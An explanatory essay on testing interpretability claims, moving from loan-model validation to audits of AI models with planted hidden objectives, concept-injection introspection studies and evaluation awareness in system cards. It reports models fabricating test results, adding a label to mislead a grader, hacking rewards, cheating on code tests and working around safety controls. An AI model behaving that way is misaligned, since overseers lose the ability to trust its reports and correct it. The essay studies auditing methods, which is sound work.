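Using random weights as a control is a weak test, and other null controls, such as shuffled repayment records, test different things. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that "irrelevant" has several meanings, and that people should not compare or interchange methods that test different meanings. A loan model that never uses the postcode may still refuse more people from some postcodes because it uses the branch where they applied. The postcode is then irrelevant to the model's calculation but still related to its decisions, so a validator has to say which kind of irrelevance she is testing.

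### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that people often lump together as "fragility". Each could affect the loan model:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimation error** | SHAP's ranking changes with the sample of borrowers | Repeating the analysis and reporting the spread |
| **Misspecification** | Debt matters only when savings are low, but the explanation gives each a separate share | Reporting how much error remains, and allowing other forms of explanation |
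| **Non-identifiability** | Two incompatible explanations fit equally well | Interventions that separate them |
| **Mismatch between measurement and claim** | A probe can read the postcode, and the report says the model uses it | Null controls and claims that match the measurement |

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network in which two internal signals, A and B, both switch on when an applicant has missed a payment. The network refuses anyone for whom at least one signal is on. If a researcher disables either signal, the network still makes all the same decisions, so the other signal seems to explain everything. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

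An intervention settles the question. The researcher takes an applicant with no missed payments and switches A on. The model refuses her, which it would not do if only B mattered. Switching B on rules out the explanation that only A matters. The researcher knew which signals to switch in this case, but finding the right interventions in a large network remains an open problem.

The paper also proposes that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, for which inputs, and how they measure success. They should then report the remaining error, the uncertainty across samples and analysis choices, and the results of null controls. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. They should also say whether their claim is about description, prediction, cause or mechanism.

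These rules would not stop a developer from choosing questions that favour a particular explanation, but a reader could see the choice. The framework exempts exploratory work meant only to produce hypotheses.

### A planted cause and a scrambled control

Null controls are also useful when researchers intervene inside a model. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied how language models explain answers they have already given. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than on the same questions without it.

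When the models then had to explain their answers, two attributed them to the expert's opinion in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and the third in 6.4 per cent. The explanations therefore usually left out a major cause. But they could not show whether a model that did not mention the opinion had still drawn on it internally while writing the explanation.

To find out, researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that represents the cue, change it, and see whether the explanation changes. The difficulty is that almost any change to a model's activations may have some effect on what it writes. Eftekharizadeh therefore counts only the excess over a matched null, an intervention produced in the same way but without information about the cue:

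specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched null

Suppose a loan model reverses 12 of 100 refusals when the applicants' debt-to-income ratios are lowered by a typical amount. If improving a randomly chosen input by a similar amount reverses 10 on average, only two of the 12 reversals are specific to debt.

Eftekharizadeh compared the pattern that represented the cue with two null patterns. One was a random pattern with the same general statistics as the model's activations. The other was fitted the same way as the cue pattern, but with the labels scrambled so that they no longer matched the option each cue named.

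The strongest effect appeared in Llama-3.2-3B, where the fitted pattern predicted differences between cues very accurately (R² of 0.95). In all three repetitions, erasing this pattern affected the start of the explanation more than erasing the random pattern did. But the pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that a null should reproduce less than half, so the result failed, though it would have looked like a success if the random pattern had been the only comparison.

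Another test copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained its answer. This moved the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run with a different cue moved them by 0.189, so the effect barely depended on which cue the model had seen.

One result did pass. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue's pattern with a different cue's had more effect than either null. But this replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled null did and about 12 times as much as the random one, so the larger change alone might explain the larger effect. The effect was also only about 0.05 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the confound, and did not adjust the rule afterwards.

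A failed test here means only that the study did not establish that the explanation used the cue, because the model might have used it in a way these interventions could not detect. All four models were small by current standards, so the study is more informative about how to test such claims than about the largest models' explanations.

### Predicting decisions with and without the explanation

An explanation can pass a null control and still add nothing to what credit officers already believed. The validator can check this by testing whether the explanation helps someone predict model decisions they have not yet seen.

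She takes 200 new applications, hides the model's decisions and has two forecasters predict them. Both forecasters see the applications and the credit officers' prior expectation, written down in advance, but only one also sees the explanation. The forecasters could be two copies of the same language model, or two groups of people assigned at random, so that nothing else differs between them.

If the explanation only repeats that heavy debt leads to refusal, the forecasters have the same information and should do equally well. The explanation therefore earns no credit for agreeing with the officers, however convincing they find it, but only for helping where their expectations were wrong or incomplete.

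The explanation must describe the model in general or come from earlier cases. An explanation of the decision the forecaster must predict could reveal the answer, as the highlighted punctuation did in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

Suppose the forecaster with the explanation gets 164 of the 200 decisions right and the other gets 160:

| | Right without the explanation | Wrong without the explanation |
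|---|---|---|
| **Right with the explanation** | 150 | 14 |
| **Wrong with the explanation** | 10 | 26 |

The forecasters made the same prediction in 176 cases, so those cases can't be used to tell whether the explanation helped. In the other 24, exactly one of them was right. The forecaster with the explanation was right in 14 of these and the one without it in 10. If the explanation were worthless, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and the forecaster who had it would be right in at least 14 about 27 per cent of the time. Being right in at least 22 would happen by chance only about once in 56,000 tries. If the forecaster without the explanation still scored 160, a split of 22 to 2 would give the other a score of 180.

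The validator can also express the result as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a useful explanation would win three-quarters of the disagreements, while a useless one would win half:

likelihood ratio = (0.75^wins × 0.25^losses) ÷ 0.5^(wins + losses)

The ratio is about 1,900 for a result of 22 to 2 and 0.29 for 14 to 10. The 14 to 10 result is therefore evidence against an explanation that useful, even though the explanation had the higher score.

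Only applications for which the explanation and the officers' expectation imply different decisions count, so the validator can save effort by selecting those, such as applications from people with heavy debts and perfect payment records. She has to select them before she sees the model's decisions.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) made a similar comparison. Earlier studies had suggested that language models can observe their own internal states, because the models could predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' activations. In one of these tasks, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example with the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three categories described the balance between its learned knowledge and the prompt.

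Singh and colleagues gave the same task to simple classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no access to the model's later processing. For Gemma 3-27B, the classifiers were right 57 and 50 per cent of the time on two versions of the task, compared with 48 and 42 per cent for the model. For Llama 3-70B, the classifiers were also slightly more accurate. The models' success therefore did not show that they had used any information about their own internal processing.

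Writing down the expected behaviour in advance also protects against reading a result generously. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Cinà, 2026) specified which words a language model should rate as unlikely if it can tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones, and then measured how unlikely the model rated them. By this test, two models had weaker language skills than standard benchmarks suggested.

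### Audits of models with planted behaviour

In a known-answer test, researchers apply an explanation method to a model whose behaviour has a cause they already know, usually because someone planted it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). An explanation that only sounded sensible would not have succeeded, because the researchers could compare it with the real objective.

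People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its agents also uncovered a hidden goal in a test model. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

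An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a helper model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and a tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because it made the model report faults it didn't have.

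Accurate, readable explanations did not always help the agent investigating a model. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. An autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, autoencoder features about AI regulation helped the agent find a model's hidden bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

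These figures are hit rates. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the results do not show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that included harmless models, reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the sabotage models had no training in concealment, and a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

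### Injecting a known concept

Researchers can also add a representation of a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations as it responded to a request about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represented bread. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added the representation to the activations during the question and answer in some trials and added nothing in others.

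Other groups have repeated the experiment on models with public weights, in papers including *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026).

| Study and model | Reported a real injection | Also named the concept | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1** | Not separated from naming | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
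| **Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B** | 4–54%, depending on the layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| **Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B** | 4–32%, depending on the layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| ***Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma 3 27B** | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| ***Did I See It or Think It?*: Qwen3-VL-8B** | 61% | 3% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate is as important as the hit rate. Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported about 40 per cent of injections, twice Opus's success rate. But it also reported an injection in 42 per cent of trials without one, so its reports were no evidence of an injection.

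Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore at least about 7 when Opus reports an injected concept and names it correctly. When Opus fails to do so, the ratio is still about 0.8, because it misses most injections. An auditor could take a report of an injected concept seriously, but would learn little if the model reported that nothing was wrong.

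The details of a report need separate checks. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" about 75 per cent of the time. Injecting a concept can itself lead a model to mention it, and Qwen3-VL-8B named the right concept less often than this effect alone would predict. Both results suggest that a model can detect something unusual and then guess what it was.

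The models may not be detecting injections as such, either. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone changing its activations. Four models often called these injections too. Lederman and Mahowald found that at one setting, an injection led Qwen3-235B to answer yes 29 per cent of the time when asked if it felt as if it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about an injected thought, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the whole result.

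Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight models with up to 15 billion parameters did no better than chance when asked whether their computation had changed. A model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, which shows that the test could have detected the ability. In two models without this training, a probe could detect the changes from the activations with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy, so the information was present but did not reach the models' answers. Lederman and Mahowald's results were more positive, which may be because their models were far larger and received different interventions.

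Training can teach a model to report injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on this task from 0.4 to 85 per cent. But reporting injected concepts accurately does not show that a model can say why it made a decision, such as refusing a loan.

### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

Planted behaviour may differ from behaviour a model picks up naturally, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge of their own models. They trained each model narrowly on one behaviour, and earlier research found that such training leaves easily read traces. A fault picked up naturally might be spread more widely through the network.

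If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses them is unlikely to find natural ones, but a method that finds them may still fail in practice. Testing several kinds of planted fault helps. In AuditBench, average success across the tools was 51 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22 per cent for the hardest, so testing only the easiest type would have given far too optimistic a result. For the hardest type, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone.

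A validator can also plant a fault that resembles one she has reason to fear. She might have the developers train a copy of the loan model to penalise customers of one branch, then check whether SHAP reveals the penalty when postcode and income carry much of the same information.

### Interventions can create unnatural cases

An intervention may push a model into a state it would never normally reach, so its response may be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Lindsey describes concept injection as an unnatural setting and found that strong injections could make a model lose its sense of identity or produce garbled text. The loan model has the same problem if the validator sets debt relative to income to zero for someone with a large mortgage, because no such applicant exists and the model never learned how to handle one.

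She can reduce this risk by taking replacement values from real applicants who are otherwise similar, and by trying changes of several sizes. If a small, realistic change has no effect and only an extreme one does, the explanation may not describe ordinary decisions. The forecasting test is a useful complement because it uses real applications without altering them, but on its own it cannot separate the effects of two inputs that always change together.

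### Scores depend on the baseline

Many tests of feature attributions remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. To remove an input, the tester has to substitute another value, called a baseline, as SHAP does. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image model in *Back to the Baseline*. They replaced the pixels each method ranked highest with a fixed colour, noise or scrambled parts of the image, among other options. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on the replacement.

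Two tests of feature importance can disagree even on a linear model. Suppose a risk score is twice an applicant's debt plus the number of missed payments, and someone has one unit of debt and four missed payments. Setting debt to zero lowers the score by 2, while setting missed payments to zero lowers it by 4, so missed payments seem more important. Adding one unit to each raises the score by 2 for debt and by 1 for missed payments, so debt seems more important. Both results are correct, but the first test measures how much each feature's current value adds to the score, while the second measures how much the score changes when the feature increases by one unit.

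A test that starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels gave steadier rankings, but most of the score came from images very unlike the model's normal inputs. Among the usual baselines, those that removed more information also produced less natural images. Picard and colleagues designed a baseline for each model that improves this trade-off, but a tester still has to choose between removing more information and keeping the images natural.

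When testing explanations of a loan refusal, the validator might use the values of typical approved applicants as the baseline, because the refused applicant wants to know what set her apart from them. Someone studying how the model responds to small changes in debt would need a different baseline. In either case, the validator should choose the baseline before seeing which explanation it favours.

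## A standard for interpretability claims in AI oversight

AI laboratories now use interpretability findings as evidence about the safety of new models, both in system cards, which report how a model performed in tests, and in safety cases, which argue from evidence that a model's risks are acceptable. An auditor who reads one of these findings has much the same problem as the validator who reads SHAP's reasons for a loan refusal. The auditor has less guidance, though, because the US bank guidance does not cover generative AI.

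Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. Its argument about the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions has eight numbered claims, including that a model is very unlikely to have a severe fault of this kind throughout its behaviour without anyone detecting it. Anthropic supports this claim partly with its alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The assessment in its system cards includes evidence from inside the model, so an interpretability finding can affect the company's overall risk estimate.

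Anthropic studies its models' internals because a clever enough model could behave well in tests while hiding its intentions. Google and OpenAI have studied the same problem through models' written reasoning, which researchers can at least compare with what the model did. Claims about internal states are harder to check because nobody can observe what a model believes.

### Three findings from Anthropic's system cards

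Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a verbaliser that Anthropic now uses to audit its models. It starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the model's activations at a single token into a short text, or readout, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the readout alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately:

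share of variation recovered = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Training never rewards a readout for being true, and readouts are readable mainly because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text that another Claude model had written. Readouts often contain false statements about the input, although general themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are also more reliable. Readers can catch errors about the input by checking it, but errors about what the model believes are much harder to catch.

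Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists ten patterns found with this tool. A Claude-based investigator searched transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. Claude then grouped the investigator's findings, and people reviewed the groups.

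In one transcript, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but readouts at several points described the conversation in terms such as "a reward-model scoring example". In another transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won "decisively" in test runs, although it had no way to run code. Readouts from that passage described the model as inventing the experiment.

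According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic intervened on the model by suppressing internal patterns linked to awareness of tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with harmful requests, but its levels of deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than two older models that had no such suppression.

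| Claim | What Anthropic tested or could verify | What rests on the finding looking sensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5.1 viewed the conversation as a graded exercise** | The conversation never mentioned graders, so the tool did not copy the idea from it | That the readout reflects the model's view, and is not the tool's own guess about an artificial conversation |
| **Mythos 5.1 knew it had made up the test runs** | The model could not have run anything | That it represented the statement as false while writing it |
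| **Awareness of tests restrained Mythos Preview** | Suppressing the patterns changed its behaviour | That the patterns stand for awareness of tests, and not for something that usually accompanies it |

The claim about grading is especially hard to distinguish from a good guess because the conversation was a test. A tool that described every artificial-looking conversation as a test would have produced a similar readout, and reviewers who knew the transcript's source would have found it perceptive.

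Anthropic judged the ten patterns to be consistent with earlier models and not a sign of serious misalignment. In June, for example, it had reported that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, and "awareness of wrongdoing" is among the ten patterns in the September card. But consistency across models is weaker evidence when the same method produced each set of findings. The September card used the same kind of investigation as the card for Claude Opus 5, so a fault in that method could make both sets of findings look alike.

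The same tool also led to a much better supported claim. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to the eventual language in the readouts well before the model used it, and almost none to other foreign languages. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They later found such examples in the training data, though the search could have found none even if the hypothesis was plausible.

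### Eight requirements

Interpretability research and bank validation already supply most of the parts of a stricter standard:

| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| **A claim with a stated scope and a result that would refute it** | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Eftekharizadeh |
| **Experts' expectations, recorded beforehand** | Inferred from the arguments about double counting and the experiments on reviewers |
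| **The method's error rates on known-answer tests** | Audits of models with planted behaviour; the need for false-alarm rates as well is inferred from the Basel back-test |
| **A null control from the same procedure** | Eftekharizadeh; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| **Better predictions than the experts' expectations give alone** | Inferred from studies that compared models' reports about themselves with simple classifiers |
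| **Rival explanations, tried and reported** | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; the 2011 bank guidance |
| **Reviewers who did not build the model or choose the tool** | Bank guidance; the condition about the tool is inferred |
| **A later comparison with deployment** | Inferred from outcomes analysis in banks |

The inferred requirements have reasons behind them, but nobody has yet tested whether they improve AI audits.

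The claim that "the model knows when it is being graded" is too vague to be shown false. A testable claim would specify the model version, the kind of conversation, the number of tokens sampled and the difference the laboratory expects between test conversations and real ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's wider risk judgements. He thinks most of the decisions are good, but calls the judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what result on a biology test would have crossed the company's threshold.

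The claim should also state which kind of relationship it asserts. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four that researchers often confuse: information is present in a model, a method attributes an effect to some part of the model, changing that part changes the output, and the model uses the information to produce the output. Evidence for any of the first three does not establish the fourth. For instance, the readouts about the invented test runs may show that the model had the information that no code had run, without showing that this information affected what it wrote.

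The auditor bases her starting probability on experts' expectations. Before anyone runs the tool, she asks the experts what they expect and how confident they are. After that, their agreement no longer counts, and she changes her belief only in response to test results.

A warning is strong evidence if the method rarely raises false alarms, but a reassurance is strong evidence only if the method rarely misses faults. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, her estimate should fall only to about 5 per cent. A safety case usually needs reassurance, so it should report how often the method misses planted faults.

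The null control must go through the whole procedure, including the search for interesting cases. If an investigator reads hundreds of readouts from a flagged transcript and picks out the most striking, the investigator should do the same with the control transcripts, without knowing which transcripts are controls. If the laboratory intervenes on the activations, it should also check that the control intervention changes them by about as much as the real one.

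As in the loan case, the auditor can check whether the readouts improve predictions by showing them to only one group of forecasters. The forecasters might predict whether the model will admit, when asked, that it never ran the test.

The alternatives to consider include other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a simple probe, or asking the model whether a transcript came from a test, might also detect test awareness. They prefer readouts because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and because the model may answer dishonestly. These are good reasons to expect the methods to give different results, and running all of them on the same transcripts would show whether they do.

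A laboratory should report its failed attempts too. Eftekharizadeh divided the test questions into three groups: one for building methods, one for choosing settings such as which layer to change, and one for the final test. Eftekharizadeh could revise a method while working on the first group but could run its final test only once. The paper reports all three methods, including two that Eftekharizadeh abandoned during development. Increasing an intervention's strength until the model's text changed would also have counted as a search.

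Independence is difficult when AI systems do much of the reviewing. Claude models investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings for the Mythos 5.1 system card. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, when told that the transcript came from another instance of Claude. A more serious concern is that related models may share blind spots, as validators with the same training do. An auditor should therefore have people or another company's model examine at least some of the transcripts.

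Comparing an interpretability claim with the model's behavior in deployment corresponds to a bank's outcomes analysis. If a laboratory concludes that its model knowingly misreports tests, it can later count how often the model does so in real use and check whether the readouts distinguish those cases from honest mistakes.

### Three verdicts

A pass mark out of eight would let a strong result on one requirement hide a failure on another. The auditor can instead give one of three verdicts, each of which permits different uses of the finding:

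| Verdict | What it requires | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| **Not established** | The claim failed a requirement, or nobody has tested it | Further investigation and inexpensive precautions |
| **Supported within scope** | The claim meets every requirement except the comparison with deployment, and holds up when others repeat the tests | Citing it in a safety case as one piece of evidence about the same model and kind of input |
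| **Fit to rely on** | The claim also agrees with what happens in deployment, and the error rates are low enough for the decision | Letting a decision depend on it, such as whether to remove another safeguard |

The lowest verdict comes from Eftekharizadeh and does not mean that the claim is false. The other two verdicts, and what each permits, are inferred from how banks limit the use of models they have not fully tested.

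The acceptable error rates depend on what could go wrong. Suppose a laboratory will act on a warning only if it has a likelihood ratio of at least 50. A method that detects half of all real faults would then need a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or less. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 harmless models or transcripts with no false alarms. AuditBench has no harmless models, so a laboratory would need to add many before giving any method the highest verdict.

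A supported claim should lapse when the laboratory retrains the model, because a readout may not have the same meaning in the new version. The auditor may not need to repeat all of the work to support the claim again.

### The graded conversation, tested against the standard

The claim that Mythos 5.1 viewed the emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise concerns a single conversation and an early version of the model. Anthropic did not name a result that would refute it. An auditor could restate it as a prediction that, in long emotional-support conversations, grading will appear in the readouts more often when the user is simulated than when real. If the rates were the same, the claim would fail.

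Nobody published the reviewers' expectations in advance, but the reviewers knew the conversation was a test. Anthropic had also found signs of the same behaviour in Mythos Preview, which had used a forbidden kind of shortcut in a program and added a label denying it. Readouts suggested the model added the label to mislead a grader. Suppose the reviewers would therefore have given the claim a probability of 0.6.

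The method's error rates are only partly known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not compare readouts with Claude Opus 4.6's true beliefs, so they changed conditions that should affect those beliefs. Readouts showed signs of test awareness more often during tests than during ordinary use. Strengthening an internal pattern for being tested made these signs more common, and weakening it made them less common. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed the same, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

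This is good evidence that readouts can help compare groups of transcripts, but it does not give a hit rate for a single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a 20 per cent rate in the readouts does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. In one test, readouts revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own written reasoning did, so the method misses some cases.

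To measure false alarms, the researchers examined 50 transcripts of people using Claude to write code. They took 50 random tokens from each and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 readouts showed awareness. Two transcripts (4 per cent) were flagged. Both were about designing tests, so they may not have been ordinary errors. Even so, two out of 50 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14 per cent.

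The investigator behind the system card did not read 50 random tokens. It searched for interesting passages, which gives a false alarm more chances to occur. If each token had an independent chance of a false alarm that added up to 4 per cent over 50 tokens, the chance over 1,000 tokens would be:

1 − 0.96^(1,000 ÷ 50) = 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56 per cent

Suppose also that 50 random tokens would reveal real awareness half the time, in which case 1,000 tokens would almost always reveal it. Starting from 0.6, the auditor's belief after a positive readout would depend heavily on how the investigator had searched:

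| Search | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 random tokens** | 4% | 12.5 | 0.95 |
| **50 random tokens, at the upper limit** | 14% | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| **1,000 tokens** | 56% | 1.8 | 0.73 |

Neighbouring tokens produce similar readouts, so the actual false-alarm rate for a long search is probably lower than 56 per cent. Anthropic also found references to grading at several points in the conversation, which is more convincing than finding only one. But without a null control that used the same search, an auditor cannot tell which row is closest to the truth.

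A known-answer test offers some further support. An AI agent with access to readouts could discover the hidden objective of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in its reward system, even without seeing the training data. This worked with an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not reveal the connection to the reward system. Error rates measured at one layer may therefore not apply at another.

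The null control would be real conversations of similar length, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use them, and the investigator would not know which conversations were real. For the prediction test, forecasters could predict in which simulated conversations the model would later write that it suspected a test. In the published example, the model did eventually consider in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay. That fits the claim, but a forecaster might have predicted it just from how artificial the conversation looked.

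At least three rival explanations remain. The tool may be adding its own guess. The model may recognise artificial text without expecting anyone to grade its reply, and artificial stories that it only has to read would help to test this. Or the model may represent almost every conversation as a graded exercise, because its training consists largely of such exercises. Real conversations would test this explanation.

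The verdict is "not established" because reviewers outside Anthropic have not repeated the analysis and there is no comparison with real emotional-support conversations. The comparison between groups of Opus 4.6 transcripts is much closer to "supported within scope", but it still needs a forecasting test and independent reviewers.

Anthropic could reasonably respond to the finding by making its tests more realistic, since that would be useful even if the readout were wrong. But it could not reasonably treat "not established" as evidence that the model was unaware. If the model did think it was being graded, its good behaviour towards the simulated user is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one. Among the limitations of its risk assessment, Anthropic lists that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

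### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter standard in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and when the inputs change. It is predictive if researchers can use it to correctly predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

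They rated four common families of methods, and none met all three criteria:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparse autoencoders** | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| **Concept bottleneck models** | Yes | Maybe | No |
| **Attention** | No | No | No |
| **Probes** | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention methods explain an output by how strongly the model weighted each part of the input. A concept bottleneck model must reason through concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. This makes its explanations easy to test by changing a concept, but also guarantees that they use terms the experts expect. The ratings are a position paper's judgements, and five of the twelve are "maybe".

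Lee and colleagues show why reproducibility is not enough with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for "doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training text is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form could represent doctors or men, and both interpretations will fit the results of every repetition on similar text. Only unusual cases, such as female doctors and men who are not doctors, can distinguish them. If the neuron responds to these men but not to female doctors, the model is not using the profession to decide the gender.

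The eight requirements include this kind of test, under "rival explanations" and "prediction". They also address problems that the three criteria leave open. A claim could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive even if researchers had tried 20 methods before finding it, or if experts could have made the same predictions without it. Recorded expectations, published failures and independent reviewers guard against these problems.

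Lee and colleagues' emphasis on reproducibility shows how narrow a claim may need to be. They cite research in which a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests was found in text formatted as a chat but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Such a feature might still support a claim about chats, but not one about the model in general. The two standards need not agree, because Lee and colleagues rate whole families of methods, whereas an auditor must judge one claim. A method with a poor general record can sometimes support a narrow claim well.

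### Cost, speed and secrecy

Laboratories release models quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for Mythos 5.1. If a standard took six months to apply, the company would already have replaced each model by the time its assessment was finished.

Most of the work doesn't have to take that long. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that tests on a finished model require no retraining. Several null controls, such as shuffling labels or randomising one block of layers, take no more compute than running the model once on the same inputs. Writing down a prediction takes almost no time, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored.

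Known-answer tests are more expensive, because someone has to train models with planted faults and harmless models for comparison. Laboratories could share and reuse these models, rechecking only a sample for each release. They could also apply the full standard only to findings that a safety case depends on. If Anthropic uses the ten patterns in the Mythos 5.1 card only to choose what to investigate next, the label "not established" is enough for all of them.

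Secrecy is a harder problem because outsiders usually cannot examine a commercial model's activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability, but it reviews only the documentation. Even a perfectly transparent document cannot show whether its authors left out a failed test.

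A laboratory could give a sealed copy of its predictions and refutation rules to an outside organisation before running the tool, and let a few reviewers repeat the analysis under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing error rates and the number of methods tried would do little to help anyone copy the model. Outsiders can also test the method on other models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and autoencoders for models with public weights.

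Some secrecy improves the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit the model with a planted objective because Sonnet 4.6 had no knowledge of the published experiment. A model trained on a description of a known-answer test could recognise the test and give the right answer without using the tool. Laboratories therefore have a good reason to keep new test cases private until they retire them, but this doesn't justify keeping the results private.

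### Testing without catastrophes

Many claims about an AI system can be tested on its ordinary responses, so validating them doesn't require waiting for a disaster, as a bank might wait for borrowers to default. Smaller incidents can also provide evidence. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, when used by staff inside the company, worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. At that rate, a million responses could contain up to 100 such cases. An auditor could compare the readouts from these cases with those from responses where the model respected the controls.

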